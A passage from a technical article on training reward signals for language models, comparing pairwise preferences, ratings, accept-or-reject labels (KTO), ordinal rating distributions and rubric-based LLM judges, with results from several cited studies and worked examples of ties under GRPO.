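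The gap of 0.8 points is also small. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench changed the best score by 0.4 points, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. Cleaner labels may account for some of the gap too. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with the widest disagreement, the score fell by one point.

A second experiment avoids the problem of the earlier training on ratings. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model. They trained it once on the collected preferences and once on converted pairs. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, the model scored 38.1 before training, 40.4 after training on the collected preferences and 32.6 after training on converted pairs.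 On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the corresponding scores were 55.7, 52.8 and 47.7. MT Bench showed almost no difference. Converted pairs did clearly worse on two of the three benchmarks, which is stronger evidence against subtraction than the RewardBench result.

### Why the two tasks might differ

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators have different expectations when they rate responses individually than when they compare them. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even if one is preferable, and no rule applied to those scores can recover which one.

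The instructions are a more specific reason for some of the difference. Annotators were supposed to call a response "slightly better" when it differed only in minor points of clarity or formatting, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. A helpfulness rating need not reflect either rule. Two annotators who follow the length rule will agree on a winner even if neither thinks it is more helpful.

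The study probably understates how much comparisons would differ from ratings collected one response at a time. Its annotators saw both responses while rating them and gave their ratings just before their preferences, so they could easily make the two consistent. A stricter test would have some annotators rate single responses and others compare pairs.

Training on ratings lets a developer accept responses above a fixed score, because a regression model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4. Bradley-Terry models, which are trained on comparisons, have no such fixed level because their loss depends only on differences between rewards. The best Bradley-Terry model's rewards for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of about −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. Such a model can rank responses to the same prompt, but its rewards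 don't show which are good enough.

### Treating winners and losers as separate examples

Reward models can also learn from one labelled response at a time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each pair into a response that won and a response that lost, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. With r for the reward, the loss is

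−ln σ(r) for a winner, and −ln σ(−r) for a loser

The classifier receives no information about which two responses were paired. It estimates the probability that a response would be preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, and the log-odds of that probability serve as the reward.

Their justification is order consistency. A reward model is order-consistent if, for any two responses, it gives the higher reward to the truly better one. That is enough for a developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, because stretching or squeezing the rewards moves the cut-point but doesn't change the order of the responses.

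The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which raises a model's average reward, because stretching the rewards unevenly can change which of two averages is higher.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees with noisy annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is useful only when the labels are nearly perfect. For example, if the model matches 99.75% of the annotators' choices, the theorem guarantees that it orders at least 75% of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are right less than about 97% of the time.

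Their experiments are more encouraging. They simulated annotators with an existing reward model and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored that response with the original model. Classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

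A winning label, though, records only that a response beat the other one in its pair, not that a rater would accept it. Suppose one pair of responses would get ratings of 5 and 4, and another pair 2 and 1. Splitting the pairs labels the 5 and the 2 as winners and the 4 and the 1 as losers. No cut-point on the ratings can reproduce those labels, because the 4 lost and the 2 won. The conversion has created an order reversal even though the rater was consistent. Labels from accept-or-reject questions would not have this problem, but the experiments did not include any.

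Ratings also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts. A thousand prompts with two rated responses each provide 1,000 pairs within prompts and almost two million across them. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But real raters may give higher scores to answers to easy questions, and the reward model would then learn which prompts are easy.

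### Learning directly from accept and reject

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. For each response, KTO calculates

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

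The reference point z is the average of r over the model's own responses, which training estimates roughly from the current batch. The loss is

λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a desirable response

λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for an undesirable one

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. Making a desirable response more likely reduces the loss only if r rises relative to z. A change that makes all the model's responses more distinctive in the same way also raises z, so it barely reduces the loss.

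KTO gives little weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. The gradient from a desirable response is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when β(r − z) is 0 but only 0.018 when it is −4. Under the classifier's loss, the corresponding factor at −4 would be 0.98. KTO's weighting protects the model from isolated labelling mistakes, but it also largely ignores some correct but difficult examples. It protects less against a badly placed cut-point, which mislabels a whole class of similar responses, so the model can learn the mistake as a pattern.

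For ratings data, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating scores above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and giving extreme scores more weight. The threshold removes the difference between a 4 and a 5, and the weighting would restore some of it. As with weights on graded preferences, the developer has to choose how much weight to add.

Moving the threshold also changes the balance of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that the desirable ones together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. If each undesirable example has a weight (λ_U) of 1 and a threshold of 3 accepts 800 of 1,000 responses, each desirable example should have a weight (λ_D) between 0.25 and 0.375. If a threshold of 5 accepts only 100, λ_D should be between 9 and 13.5. For tasks where avoiding bad responses matters most, such as preventing toxicity,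 they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight than the desirable ones.

In KTO's original tests, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the UltraFeedback dataset solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO. When KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved the data, the model solved 50.0%. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, and KTO still outperformed DPO. Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of model, as in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), and to factual accuracy, as in *MR-Align* (2025).

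The original tests of KTO do not show that direct verdicts are as good as preferences, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels by splitting preference pairs. They labelled the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of four responses to each prompt, and Wang and colleagues describe a common way to convert these into pairs, in which the response with the highest average rating is preferred to one of the others, chosen at random. If KTO is trained on pairs made this way, a response that averaged 8 out of 10 can be labelled undesirable because another averaged 9. Converting the ratings directly into verdicts with a single cutoff would have kept the 8 on the accepted side.

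### A distribution over ratings

Developers can also combine comparisons with coarse ratings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, train a language model to assign probabilities to ratings from 1 to 9 for each response. They train it on pairs of responses, and the loss is −ln of the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8 and the rejected one a 6 or a 7, that probability is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the chance that both get a 7, which the loss penalises as much as a wrong ordering.

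Training on pairs alone doesn't fix the level of the ratings, because rating two responses 9 and 8 satisfies the loss as well as rating them 2 and 1. Chen and colleagues therefore also label each response bad, normal or good, covering ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. If both responses are good, training rewards only ratings that are both between 7 and 9, with the chosen response rated higher. A cutoff would have lost the order of these two responses, and splitting the pair would have labelled one of them a failure.

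When the labels differ, confining the ratings to their labelled regions already puts every "good" rating above every "normal" one, so training doesn't reward raising a 7 to a 9. Chen and colleagues extend the permitted combinations of ratings beyond these regions to form a triangle, so that training again rewards a wider gap. This improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers.

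The basic version with 32 billion parameters beat the same model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks. The quality labels raised ranking accuracy on correct and incorrect answers from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. Chen and colleagues blame errors in the labels, which came mostly from an AI system with simple manual corrections.

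The improvement in calibration matters more for accept-or-reject decisions. Training with the labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points on RewardBench responses that GPT-4o and people had sorted into the three levels. The model trained with the labels also scored most of 100 excellent responses between 7 and 9, and most of 100 poor ones between 1 and 3. Those responses were extreme by design, so they don't show how well the model separates a weak "good" from a strong "normal", which is where a cut at 7 would fall.

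Using the most likely rating instead of the expected one reduced accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, largely because so many responses tied.

### Checklists and ratings as rewards

Ratings can guide training without a reward model if an LLM judge scores each response as the model being trained produces it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

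In one version, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. In another, it answered yes or no to each item of a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of items the response satisfied. In a third, it read the rubric but gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The table includes only versions that used ratings from 1 to 10, and shows their scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test.

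| What the judge saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues found that giving the judge a rubric raised the score by 8 to 12 points without any change in the rating scale. Rating with a rubric also did better overall than adding up yes-or-no items. The advantage of rubrics in their study therefore comes from telling the judge what to look for, and is not evidence that binary rewards are better than ratings.

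The comparison between the two rubric versions doesn't isolate the effect of format either. The judge can vary how it weighs the items when it gives one rating, whereas the sum uses fixed weights that Gunjal and colleagues chose by hand. Removing the importance labels in a separate test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights may not have helped. HealthBench is also made up of rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini scored responses both during training and in the final evaluation. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to give the judge the same criteria in both cases and change only whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a rating.

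### When every response gets the same reward

A coarse reward can prevent the model from learning from some prompts in this kind of training. Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If all 16 responses have the same reward, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

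Suppose a judge gives 10% of responses a 6, 25% a 7, 40% an 8, 20% a 9 and 5% a 10. The table compares these ratings with two cutoffs and with a checklist of seven equally weighted items, where a response has an independent 80% chance of satisfying each item.

| Reward | Pairs of responses that tie | Groups of 16 that tie completely |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 28% | almost none |
| Accept at 8 or higher | 55% | 0.1% |
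| Accept at 7 or higher | 82% | 19% |
| Seven yes-or-no items | 27% | almost none |

A checklist of binary items separates responses about as well as the ten-point rating here, so the problem is relying on a single verdict rather than asking binary questions. Ties also become more common as a model improves. When a judge accepts 95% of responses, 44% of groups tie completely, and when it accepts 99%, 85% do.

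Weighting checklist items unequally usually reduces ties between responses but can create unwanted ones. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. A response that satisfies one essential item therefore ties with one that misses it but satisfies an important and an optional item.

Breaking ties between responses helps only if they really differ in quality. If 15 responses are rated 8 and one is rated 7, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the lower-rated response a score of −3.87, the same score it would get if it were rated 1. When a judge's ratings vary between 7 and 8 on repeated runs, a finer scale can turn that random variation into a strong training signal, whereas accepting every response rated 7 or higher would give all 16 the same reward.

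*Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring responses one at a time limits how well training can tell them apart, and proposes comparing them in pairs. Pairwise comparison doesn't depend on the points of a scale, but comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 judgements instead of 16. If the judge's probabilities are informative, developers can instead use the probability of acceptance as the reward, which takes fewer judgements. Two responses with acceptance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 then no longer tie, and the reward is still based on the decision that the developer cares about.
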